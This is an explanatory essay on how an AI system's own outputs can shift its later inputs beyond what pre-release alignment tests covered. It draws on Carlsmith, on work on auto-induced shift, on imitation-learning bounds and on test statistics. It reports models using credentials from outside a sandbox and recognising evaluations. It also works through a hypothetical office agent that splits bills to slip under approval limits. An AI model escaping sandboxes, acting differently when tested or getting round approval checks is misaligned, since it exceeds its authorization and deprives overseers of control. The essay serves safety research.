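# Self-induced input drift and the limits of pre-deployment alignment testing

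## What does testing before release show, and how can a system change its own inputs?

Self-induced input drift is a change in a deployed AI system's inputs caused by the system's own earlier outputs or actions. It matters to AI safety because companies decide whether to release a system largely based on tests, and testers can try only some of the inputs it could receive in use. A system may behave well on all the tested inputs and still have latent misalignment, meaning misbehaviour that some input would trigger but that has not yet appeared. If its own activity keeps changing its inputs, it could reach such an input without anyone attacking or modifying it.

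Suppose a company has an AI agent run its office. The agent works by itself, using tools such as email and a calendar to pay small invoices, book rooms and answer suppliers. It runs on a language model, and nothing the model reads in one session carries over to the next unless it is stored. So every evening the agent writes notes to a file, and every morning a new instance (a separate running copy of the model, with its own working text, or context) reads the file before doing anything else. After a month, the agent starts each day by reading thirty days of its own notes.

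### What developers test before release

Before releasing a system, developers use tests to build a case that it will behave acceptably in use. This case is called pre-deployment assurance. For the most capable models, companies publish much of it in a system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes such cards as technical reports on how a company develops, evaluates and deploys a system.

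Companies run a wide range of tests before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, its skill at hacking and AI research, its answers to harmful requests, and its conduct as an agent that writes code or operates a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a separate section on alignment, with tests of whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users. Companies also use red-teaming, in which people or other models attack a system to find what breaks it.

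In one recent test, Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Three outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, also tested the underlying model before release. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but Anthropic chose the scenarios used to measure it.

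Companies then use the results to argue for an overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 bases its argument on experience with earlier models, the company's alignment assessment, and the claim that the model could not have undermined that assessment. One heading reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment", so Anthropic did not claim good behaviour in every context. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

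Pre-deployment tests can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026), the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to users. Developers don't rely only on these tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public, with monitoring across most settings. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies schedule evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

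The office agent's developer would test it in much the same way. Testers would give it a mock inbox, perhaps with a folder it must not open and an invoice that looks slightly wrong, and a notes file so that the morning routine works. Suppose the agent passes every test. It will have done so with notes that the testers wrote, or with a few days' worth of notes that it wrote itself.

### Alignment relative to a set of inputs

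A pass of this kind covers only some inputs. Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, provides terms for describing this limit precisely. It counts behaviour as misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it arises from the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has made a mistake, but its behaviour is not misaligned in this sense. Misaligned behaviour is competent, and Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

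Carlsmith calls a system *fully aligned* if it does not behave in a misaligned way on any input that the laws and basic conditions of the physical universe allow, and *practically aligned* if it does not do so on any input it will actually receive. Practical alignment therefore depends on the inputs, so the same model can have it in one job but not in another. Carlsmith's example is an electricity grid controller with a flaw in its objectives that makes it supply only one of two towns during certain kinds of storm. The flaw would never show in a place without such storms.

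Carlsmith splits the designers' task in two. They must make the system such that its objectives cause no misbehaviour on some set of inputs X, and they or other decision-makers must restrict the inputs it receives to X. (Carlsmith states the task for misaligned power-seeking, the kind of misbehaviour that worries him most, but the logic holds for any kind.) If B stands for the bad inputs, those on which this particular system would misbehave, and D for the inputs it will in fact receive, then:

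- full alignment means that B is empty;
- practical alignment means that B and D have no member in common;
- the two-part task is to ensure that B and X have no member in common, and that D lies wholly inside X.

A system is guaranteed to be practically aligned if its designers get its objectives right on a set of inputs X and keep its inputs within X. It may also behave well on inputs outside X, but without that guarantee. The larger X is, the less designers need to restrict the inputs, and a fully aligned system needs no such restrictions. Carlsmith expects full alignment with respect to power-seeking to be very difficult for advanced systems that plan. He finds practical alignment harder to judge in the abstract, because it depends on how a system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact.

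A system can behave perfectly on X and still have a flaw that appears on inputs just outside it. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead. It then behaves exactly as the developers wanted on every maze like those in training, and goes wrong only when someone puts the arrow elsewhere.

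For the office agent, an input is everything in its context when it acts: its instructions, the inbox and the notes. Because this context is different every morning, X has to be a class of inputs, such as "ordinary office correspondence plus notes of the sort we tested", rather than a list that testers have checked individually. Nobody has precisely defined the boundary of that class.

### Distribution shift with and without the system's help

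Carlsmith observes that practical alignment is easier to secure when a system is used in conditions closer to those in which people have seen it behave well. An input distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. Distribution shift is any difference, whatever its cause, between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a system and those it receives later.

Much of machine learning assumes that each data point comes independently from one fixed distribution. A system whose decisions affect people can break this assumption by changing its own data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They contrast two driving aids. A crash predictor that learned from summer data and then meets snowy roads faces a distribution shift that it did not cause. A system that warns drivers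 of imminent collisions changes its own data, because drivers who heed the warnings do not crash. That change is the purpose of the product, and Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts are not bad in themselves.

The year-end rush of invoices is a change that comes from outside the office agent, and so is an email in which a fraudster has hidden instructions for it. The growing notes file is self-induced drift. A tester can collect last December's invoices before the agent starts work, but what the notes contain on the ninetieth day depends on what the agent does on the eighty-nine days before. To find out, the tester has to run the agent for that long or simulate it.

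Krueger and colleagues tested whether training can lead a system to shift its inputs *because* the shifted inputs are easier to handle. In their simplest experiment, a program predicted two random numbers, each averaging zero, so zero was always the right guess. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable, and hence easier to predict, at the next step. Ordinary training produced guesses of zero. When they added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, learners often guessed above 0.5 instead, although the measure of success had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same addition produced earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests. Drift was built into that simulation, so the result shows what can speed drift up but doesn't estimate its size on a real platform.

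Self-induced drift does not require such an incentive. The same paper notes that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally. The office agent's notes pile up whatever its objectives are.

### How outputs come back as inputs

The most direct way a system can change its own inputs is within a single conversation. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the context it uses to produce the next. Over a long trajectory (the whole sequence of inputs and actions in one task), the model's own earlier replies and the results of its commands can come to fill most of that context. If the office agent wrongly writes at nine o'clock that a supplier has agreed to a discount, that sentence is still in its context at noon and looks like any other fact.

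Notes and memory files carry text from one session to the next, usually in shortened form. On Monday the agent records that it paid a small invoice without the manager's approval because she was away. By Friday, after several rounds of summary, the file may say that small invoices need no approval, and the new instance has no other record to check. Memory can also add abilities. Carlsmith points out that some inputs make a system more capable, and that a system that learns how to break into bank accounts becomes more likely to consider doing so. A note saying where the finance team keeps its passwords would be such an input. Carlsmith also points out that designers may want systems that learn and remember as they work.

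When an agent edits shared code or documents, it may later read its own changes as input, and other people may rely on them too. Suppose it rewrites a rule while tidying a company's purchasing guidelines. A month later, the agent and the staff both consult the guidelines as company policy, and none of the staff remember who wrote that rule.

Other instances of the model can also read its output. If one copy handles invoices, another handles travel, and they message each other, each one's output becomes the other's input. Deployment-time spread is misbehaviour that begins in one instance and reaches others through shared text, memory or systems. OpenAI treats contact between agents as something to contain during research. Its red teams have strong models try to communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from.

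A system's outputs can also return to it as inputs through the public web, though more slowly and less directly. An agent that posts supplier reviews or forum answers may later find them in a search and mistake them for independent confirmation.

A system can also change who its users are and how they behave. Krueger and colleagues describe both effects in a news recommender. Inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. Seeing a fake story also makes it seem more accurate to the reader, which presumably raises their interest in similar stories. In the office, staff may notice that the agent pays faster when a request includes the word "urgent", and soon most requests include it, whether or not they are urgent.

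Last, outputs can become training data. A developer may train the next version of an agent on logs of its work. Text from one model also ends up in the training data of others, sometimes against the wishes of the first model's developer. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that outsiders train models on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale.

Companies build most of these loops deliberately. An office agent without notes would book the same room twice.

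### Test recognition and changes to the weights

Separately from input drift, a model may pass a test and then behave badly in use because it recognises the test and behaves differently there. Carlsmith retells an early case from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from replicating too fast, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to pause replication whenever they were in the test environment. When he randomised the environment's inputs to disguise it, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them slipped through.

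Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell evaluations from real use even when it does not say so. The blogger Mowshowitz, who quotes this finding in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees with the company that the effect on results is so far small. Since then, according to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it also draws on other evidence, including interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings.

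Test recognition and self-induced drift can each cause misbehaviour without the other. An office agent that recognises tests could misbehave on its first morning, with an empty notes file, because it has picked up some cue that the office is real. With drift alone, the agent might respond to each input exactly as it would have in the laboratory, and go wrong in the third month because by then it is receiving inputs that nobody tried there. A test that no model could tell from real use would remove the first problem, but it would not remove the second if it reproduced only the first week of work. The two problems can also combine, since three months of detailed notes about real suppliers are good evidence to the agent that it is not in a test.

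Changing a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, is different from changing its inputs. Carlsmith defines "inputs" as information that reaches the system through channels its designers intended. He excludes direct changes to the weights, remarking that a soldier's loyalty need not withstand arbitrary brain surgery. By this definition the notes file is an input, but retraining on the agent's logs is not, even though the agent wrote them. If the developer installs a retrained model, a different system reads the old notes file.

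## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to work?

The argument that a system can drift beyond what its tests covered combines two passages from Carlsmith's 2021 report. The first is about how far developers can control a system's circumstances. Carlsmith writes that, ideally, the inputs a system meets in use would come from the same distribution as its training inputs. He thinks this will be very difficult, if not impossible, to ensure, especially for systems that understand what power over people and the world would let them do. One reason is that the world changes, and the system's own actions can change it. Another is that a system may have more influence after release than it had in the laboratory. That extra influence is itself a change in the system's inputs, and a sophisticated system might recognise it.

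The other passage concerns when a failure appears. Carlsmith would rather a system encounter bad inputs during testing, when developers have more control over it and often try to provoke misbehaviour. Some systems may misbehave then without anyone detecting it. But he also allows that a system could behave well throughout testing, without hiding anything, and fail only after release, because deployment brings inputs, opportunities and capabilities that the tests were poorly suited to anticipate.

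Carlsmith mentions the system's own actions only in a parenthesis, and he does not say that they lead towards bad inputs. Filling in that step gives an argument with five premises:

1. Tests support the expectation of good behaviour only on inputs like those tested.
2. The system would misbehave on some other inputs.
3. The system's own outputs move its inputs towards those bad ones.
4. It reaches a bad input before anyone notices the drift and corrects it.
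5. What it then does causes serious harm.

Suppose the office agent has learned to keep the queue of unpaid invoices empty, when its developer wanted it to pay what the company owes. In the tests, both aims led to the same behavior, because large invoices went to the manager and she answered at once. In the fifth week of real use she is slow to answer, so the agent pays a large bill in two halves, each just below the limit for approval. It writes in its notes that split payments clear faster. Later instances read the note and do the same, and by the third month the agent is paying large sums that no person has approved. No tester had ever given the agent a notes file containing the line it wrote.

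### What would show each premise to be false

One premise is that tests are evidence of good behaviour only on inputs like those tested. This is partly a matter of logic, because a test records what a system did on one input, and anything further is an inference. (Even among inputs of the tested kind, a finite number of clean runs leaves room for rare failures.) How far the inference can extend is an empirical question. In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith remarks that he can be quite confident his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had the chance. That confidence comes from knowing the friend well. A comparable understanding of how an AI system works inside would refute the premise, and so might a long record of successful predictions about untested conditions. Carlsmith thinks such understanding is hard to get because today's systems are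 opaque. He also notes that developers may obtain only a few examples of tasks that take many calendar months, and a notes file from the ninetieth day is an input from that kind of task.

The second premise, latent misalignment, is also empirical, but testing can confirm it and cannot refute it. A bad input found in testing shows that the system was misaligned on that input, and the developer will try to train the flaw away. If testers find none, the system may have no flaw, or they may have missed it. The premise would be false if the system were fully aligned, and full alignment may require less than it seems to. Carlsmith notes that a fully aligned system need not share all its designers' values. It could shut itself down in a controlled way, or ask a person, whenever it received an input its designers hadn't meant it to handle. An office agent that did this reliably would have few bad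 inputs or none. But it would have to recognise that an input was unfamiliar, which is difficult when each morning's notes differ very little from the previous morning's.

Current models fall short of full alignment, as Anthropic's concession about Claude Opus 4.6 shows.

The argument is specific to self-induced drift because it claims that a system's own outputs lead it towards inputs that make it misbehave. Long runs could refute this claim by showing that the system's inputs settle close to those its testers used, or that they move far from them without reaching any that make it misbehave. The runs have to use the system in question or a very similar one, since another system will produce different outputs.

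The fourth premise is that the system first receives a bad input before anyone corrects the drift. Whether this holds depends on the operator as much as on the system. A company whose accountant reads the agent's notes every Friday will correct drift much sooner than one that looks only when a supplier complains. A good record of operators catching drift in time would refute the premise for deployments like theirs.

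Whether harm is serious depends partly on a value judgement and partly on what the system can reach. Operators can make the fifth premise false by limiting the system's options. For example, an agent that cannot move money cannot pay a bill without approval, whatever its notes contain. Carlsmith contrasts a bridge failure, where the harm is limited and passive, with the escape of an engineered virus from a laboratory, where the virus spreads and becomes harder to contain. He thinks capable systems that seek power are more like the virus. Deployment-time spread would strengthen that comparison, though the office agent in the example is closer to the bridge.

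All five premises must be true of the same deployment. In his six-premise argument about catastrophe, Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, and the premises here need to be estimated the same way. For instance, serious harm is less likely if drift can reach only those bad inputs on which the system merely pads its reports.

### Does it matter that the system caused the shift?

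A sceptic can accept that distribution shift is dangerous and still see nothing special about the self-induced kind. If a notes file would make the agent misbehave, it will do so whether the agent or a clerk wrote it or a fraudster planted it. On this view, developers should prepare for unfamiliar inputs in general, whatever their source.

Research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns by copying an expert's recorded decisions, gives this view some support. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) discusses a car that learns from recordings of human drivers. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so the car learns to repeat its last action. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues call this problem "simply another manifestation of covariate shift", meaning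 a change in how often each input occurs while the right response to each stays the same. Other researchers had blamed such failures on confusion about cause and effect.

The sceptic is right that the cause of the shift doesn't matter at the moment of failure, but it does matter earlier, when testers are trying to find out what inputs the system will meet. Standard methods of correcting for covariate shift need a sample of the new inputs. In the driving case, those inputs result from the decisions of the system that needs correcting, which Spencer and colleagues call a chicken-or-egg problem. Self-induced drift differs from most other shifts in three ways that matter for testing.

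One reason pre-deployment tests can miss self-induced input drift is that data from earlier systems do not contain it. Last year's office software, for example, did not write the kind of notes the new agent will write. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in a marketplace. A reservation-booking agent passes its evaluation when only a handful of other agents are competing for slots. Six months later, dozens are competing and their strategies have adapted, partly because companies deployed agents like this one. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) raises a related possibility for updates, that a new version of an agent does better than the old one in a comparison test but worse under the conditions its own deployment creates.

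There is good evidence that conversations with an older model can still be very useful for testing a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that people had held with an older OpenAI model, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they did this with conversations begun with GPT-5.2 and with conversations begun with GPT-5.4 itself. The two results differed by a factor of at most about 2.5, which shows how much the measurement depends on which model wrote the earlier replies and which model's users wrote the messages.

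The method's worst error was far bigger. It predicted that a behaviour the company calls calculator hacking would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, and the rate later measured in real use was 35.2. But Williams and colleagues trace their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real settings, including their tools. They also report that simulating several turns instead of one brought no meaningful improvement in early trials.

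For ordinary chat with two closely related models, using the new model's own conversations changed the rates fairly little. The comparison left out coding sessions, business accounts and software that calls the model directly, which is where agents do most of their long work. Graders also judged only the final reply, so they could not have detected a fault that builds up over weeks of notes. The result weakens the claim that old data are useless, but it provides little evidence about a ninety-day notes file, since the older conversations contained nothing similar.

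The second difference is that self-induced drift can compound. Suppose a learner makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations that its expert's recordings cover, and then acts alone for *T* steps. If its mistakes had no effect on what came next, it would make *T*ε of them on average. If each mistake can carry it into situations the expert never showed it, where it errs more often, the total can grow as fast as *T*²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, the average would be 0.1 mistakes in the first case and at most 10 in the second. If the first mistake made every later step wrong, the average would be about five. A hundred separate tests of single steps would probably show no mistakes.

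The quadratic figure is a worst case. Spencer and colleagues show that compounding vanishes if the learner can copy the expert exactly, and they found that the commonly used benchmarks were so easy that plain copying did very well. Compounding is also limited if the expert at least occasionally visited every situation the learner will reach. If the learner meets no situation more than *C* times as often as the expert did, the bound on its extra cost grows with *T* times *C* instead of *T* squared. But if the learner reaches situations the expert never visited, no finite *C* exists, and the only sure remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner has reached.

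These theorems count every departure from the expert, including honest mistakes, so they do not measure misalignment. They do suggest that even a few trial runs with long, self-written notes files would be very useful, because such inputs would then be rare in testing instead of absent.

The third difference is correlation. If a thousand companies run the office agent on the same model, all the copies have the same weights and so the same bad inputs. They probably also shorten their notes in similar ways, so they may drift in similar directions at similar speeds. Outside causes can also affect many copies at once, as the year-end rush does, but a developer can predict the rush from the calendar. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents which appear safe when tested separately may produce an unsafe result when their decisions interact. One advantage of correlation for developers is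 that the first copy to go wrong, if somebody notices it, is a warning about all the others.

The sceptic's point narrows the argument but does not defeat it. Self-induced drift is a kind of distribution shift, so a system that handled every shift well would handle this one too. For any other system, it is the kind of shift that testers are least able to collect examples of in advance.

### Why would drift run towards bad inputs?

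Another doubt is whether drift makes inputs worse. By definition it need not, and a system's outputs might just as easily make its inputs safer. Suppliers may learn to use the invoice format the agent handles best, and the agent's notes may become short and routine. After two months, its daily inputs could be more predictable than those in the test inbox.

Some experiments do find that drift levels off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured at each turn how far a model's likely next words diverged from those of GPT-4.1, used as a reference model that keeps to the original goal. In one task the model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while the user kept asking for a chattier style. In another it played a customer dealing with a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated around a level typical of each model. Reminders of the goal lowered that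 level, and for one small model the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

The runs lasted only eight to ten turns. Dongre and colleagues estimated each level by checking whether high divergence tended to fall again, but measurement noise alone would produce some of that pattern. They studied only whether models lose track of the context, which they distinguish from departing from intended values. A stable level can also be high. In the bullet-point task, the two Llama models settled at divergences of about 15 and 17.5, while GPT-4.1 stayed near 0.7.

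Where drift settles matters more. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports the view that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. If that is right, and the training mostly reinforced good conduct, a system left to itself should drift towards safety.

The subject of the conversation also seems to matter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far models' internal activity moved from their default assistant character over conversations of up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 playing the user. Models stayed within the normal range when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The simulated user's messages caused much of this movement, so it was only partly self-induced.

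*ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models from 10 organisations and finds that some drift substantially from their assistant character during long coding sessions. Compaction, in which software replaces a long context with a summary, did not reliably undo the drift, but a single corrective "anchor" in the context largely did. The drift appeared mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves, so these results do not show that it leads to dangerous behaviour.

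Even so, drift in random directions would not be harmless. Developers try to remove the bad inputs they find, so the remaining ones lie mostly outside the tested set. A system is about as safe as its tests suggested while its inputs stay in that set, and less safe once they leave it. Suppose, for illustration, that one long deployment in ten leaves the tested set, and that one in a hundred of those meets a bad input before anyone steps in. The risk for a company running one deployment is then one in a thousand, but among ten thousand such companies, about ten would have trouble. The ordinary notes written by the other 9,990 systems would not offset the harm. Carlsmith makes a similar point about separate decisions to release AI systems, where small risks can add up across many actors.

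The objection therefore defeats the claim that drift will *probably* lead a given system to misbehave, unless something pushes the system towards bad inputs. In the braking car example, the push comes from an error that enters the system's own input and makes the same error more likely. Greater access can also push a system towards bad inputs, because an agent that does well tends to receive more permissions, and some inputs are bad only because they offer an opportunity that the tests never did.

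### Must the system want the drift?

A third possible push is that the system gains from the drift, though the argument does not require this. The agent that split its payments was trying to empty its queue and had no aim for what its notes would look like in the third month. If a system did want its inputs to change, that would supply the missing direction, but it would also be a different danger, that of a planner acting against its developers, which might well hide its aims during testing.

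Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied a case between accidental and planned drift, in which training favours drift although nobody asked for it. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score, *hidden* if the learner acts as though the incentive were not there, and *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it, given enough capacity and training. A system's incentive to shift its own inputs may stay hidden for years because the training method cannot detect the delayed reward. A change in the method may then reveal it.

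They built two small "unit tests" to detect this. In one, a program predicts two random numbers. The other is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A program that always cooperates scores 0 per round and one that always defects scores −½, but defecting always gives the higher score in the present round. They told the program to maximise only its score in the present round, so defecting is the intended behaviour, and steady cooperation means that the program is giving up points now to improve its own future inputs.

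| Setting | Behaved as intended | Pursued the drift | With context swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting two numbers | Ordinary gradient training | Population-based training, mostly with large populations | Close to the ordinary result |
| Dilemma against one's past self | Ordinary training on immediate reward | Population-based training; another outer training loop, if it looked more than one step ahead; Q-learning in 10 of 30 runs | Close to the ordinary result, except up to 20% cooperation with small populations and very frequent copying; Q-learning always passed |
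| Simulated news recommender | No pass mark, since users drift in any case | Population-based training sped up and enlarged the drift | No clear effect on the drift |

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed for a reason unrelated to looking ahead. A program that mostly repeats its previous move will usually have cooperated in the last round whenever it cooperates in this one, and it credits the reward it now receives for the earlier move to the present one. This happened only from a particular starting point, and the program always learned to defect from others.

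Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as the remedy. They trained several learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment, and moved every learner to a different copy at each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next. Population-based training keeps the learners that score better than their rivals, so helping a rival is no longer worthwhile. This works in the two unit tests because the copies are interchangeable and the right behaviour is the same in every copy.

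The recommender's copies all began with the same ten types of user, but they did not stay interchangeable. The stories shown changed who came back and what they liked, and after a few hundred steps a single type usually dominated. As the audiences grew apart, the best recommendation in one copy could be wrong in another, so a learner moved repeatedly between copies kept meeting users it did not know. Krueger and colleagues therefore thought the remedy unsuitable here and ran it for completeness. It mostly hampered learning under ordinary training, and under population-based training it did not noticeably slow or shrink the drift. No remedy of this type can remove drift that happens without an incentive.

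Population-based training produced more drift than ordinary training only among recommenders that predicted clicks with more than about 60% accuracy. Below that, it produced less. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners could pick up the incentive, which makes the result relevant to more capable systems.

These were tiny programs, one with a single adjustable number, in environments designed to include an incentive to cause drift. They still show that the score a developer chooses does not determine whether a system will pursue drift, because two training methods that use the same score can produce opposite results. An office agent with fixed weights undergoes no such selection from day to day, so any drift in its notes would be incidental. That would change if its developer ran several versions for months and kept the one with the best results.

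## How much does a clean test result prove once inputs start to move?

A clean test run is evidence only about inputs like those tested, and the failure rate it can rule out on those inputs can be calculated. Suppose a system misbehaves on a fraction *p* of inputs, and testers draw *n* inputs independently from that same mix. The chance that every test comes out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* clean tests, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that mix is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

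If a model passed all of Anthropic's roughly 1,800 sandbox scenarios, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 600. With 300,000 clean tests, the bound would be 1 in 100,000. Both bounds apply only to the distribution of inputs that the tests came from.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that testers recognise every failure. If testers make 300,000 tests by rewording 3,000 scenarios, they may learn little more than they would from 3,000 tests, which would put the bound nearer 1 in 1,000. Graders also miss failures. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not been tracking. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. The audit found none, so under these assumptions they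 could rule out new kinds more common than 2.86 in 100,000. That bound is nearly seven times higher than the 0.43 in 100,000 that the rule of three gives for a sample of that size.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose the office agent has one flaw. When its notes contain a line saying split payments clear faster, it splits a large bill on one morning in ten. One in a million of the testers' mock notes files contains such a line, and each test is one day's work with one file. The failure rate in testing is therefore one in ten million. Over 300,000 tests, the developer should expect 0.03 failures, and the chance of seeing none is about 97%.

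A clean run was almost as likely with the flaw as without it. Someone who gave the flaw a 50% chance before the test should lower that to about 49% afterwards. The developer's statistics are sound, and the bound of 1 in 100,000 is correct, since the true rate on test inputs is a hundred times lower.

Now a million companies use the agent, and over three months the notes it writes make the line more common. The agent's weights don't change, and neither does its response to any given notes file.

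| Share of notes files with the line | Failure rate | Failures a day among a million agents | Highest rate that 300,000 clean tests still rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (as in testing) | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | above 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | above 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | above 1 in 10 |

At a share of 1%, the failure rate is 100 times the bound the developer could honestly have reported. Ten thousand companies have the line in their notes, and each has a split bill about every ten days. How soon anyone would notice depends on who reads the payment records.

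The last column of the table uses the density ratio, which is how many times more often an input occurs in use than in testing. If no input becomes more than *C* times as common, the failure rate in use can't exceed *C* times the failure rate in testing, so after *n* clean tests the bound is *C* times 3/*n*. In the bottom row, *C* is 10,000 and the clean run excludes only failure rates above 1 in 10. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 after a shift of that size would take 30 million clean tests. If the line had never appeared in the testers' files, the ratio would be infinite and no number of tests would be enough.

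A tester who knew which line to plant would need few tests to find the flaw. If the agent fails on one morning in ten when its notes file contains the line, 29 tests on such files have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. Those 29 tests would be far more informative than the 300,000, but the tester would have to guess what the agent will write to itself.

These numbers are made up, and the size of the shift matters most. In the middle row, the line could become a hundred times more common before the original bound failed, so a clean run leaves some margin. Williams and colleagues found a factor of about 2.5 in ordinary chat, which a developer could allow for by running two and a half times as many tests. Nothing comparable limits the factor for an agent that has been reading its own notes for three months.

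For some common tests the ratio is very large before any drift begins. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a scenario in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. One of their examples tells a model that its weights will be retired tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. They compare this with what an agent in that position would actually read, where the news of the replacement is in one cheerful email among messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a list of files. The model may never encounter the question in the form the test used.

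More tests of the same kind do not help once inputs start to move. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that using tests to infer how a model will behave in use assumes stationarity, meaning that both settings bring out similar behaviour. When that assumption fails, several policies that differ widely outside the tests fit the same test record, and no finite amount of observed behaviour can tell them apart. The paper is about models that recognise tests, but the point also holds for an agent that does not recognise them and merely receives different inputs.

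### Compounding within a long task

The example above treats a day's work as one draw from a distribution. In a long task, however, drift can start with a single mistake and grow within the same trajectory. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this for learners that copy an expert and introduced the quadratic bound.

The learner errs at a rate ε per step in the situations that the expert's runs reach, so over *T* steps the chance of at least one mistake along the expert's path is at most *T*ε. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so ε still applies. After the mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went, where ε no longer applies, and in the worst case it receives a penalty of one for every step of the run. In the earlier example of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance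 of a first mistake is at most 10%, so the worst-case average penalty is 10% of 100, or ten.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the cost really does grow with the square of *T*. One of their examples, which they take from earlier work by Kääriäinen, is a program that learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item. In use it has to work from its own previous prediction. Its expected number of mistakes over *T* steps is

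*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

The formula fits a sequence in which one slip makes every later item wrong until another slip reverses it. With ε = 0.001, it gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and about 284 in 1,000. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the figures would be 0.1 and 1. Language models are in a similar position because they learn largely by predicting the next piece of human-written text, but in use they continue from their own text.

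Clean single-step tests can still leave room for many failures when an agent performs long tasks. Suppose 300,000 clean one-step tests show that ε is below 1 in 100,000. An agent that takes 1,000 steps per task could still leave the tested path in up to 1% of tasks, or 10,000 times a day at a million tasks a day. If each test had instead been a complete 1,000-step task, 300,000 clean results would have lowered that limit to about ten a day, but the testing would have taken a thousand times as many steps.

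### Training on the situations the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself, so that it reaches situations of its own making.
3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
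4. The learner trains again on all the data gathered so far, and the process returns to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the version that does best on validation runs.

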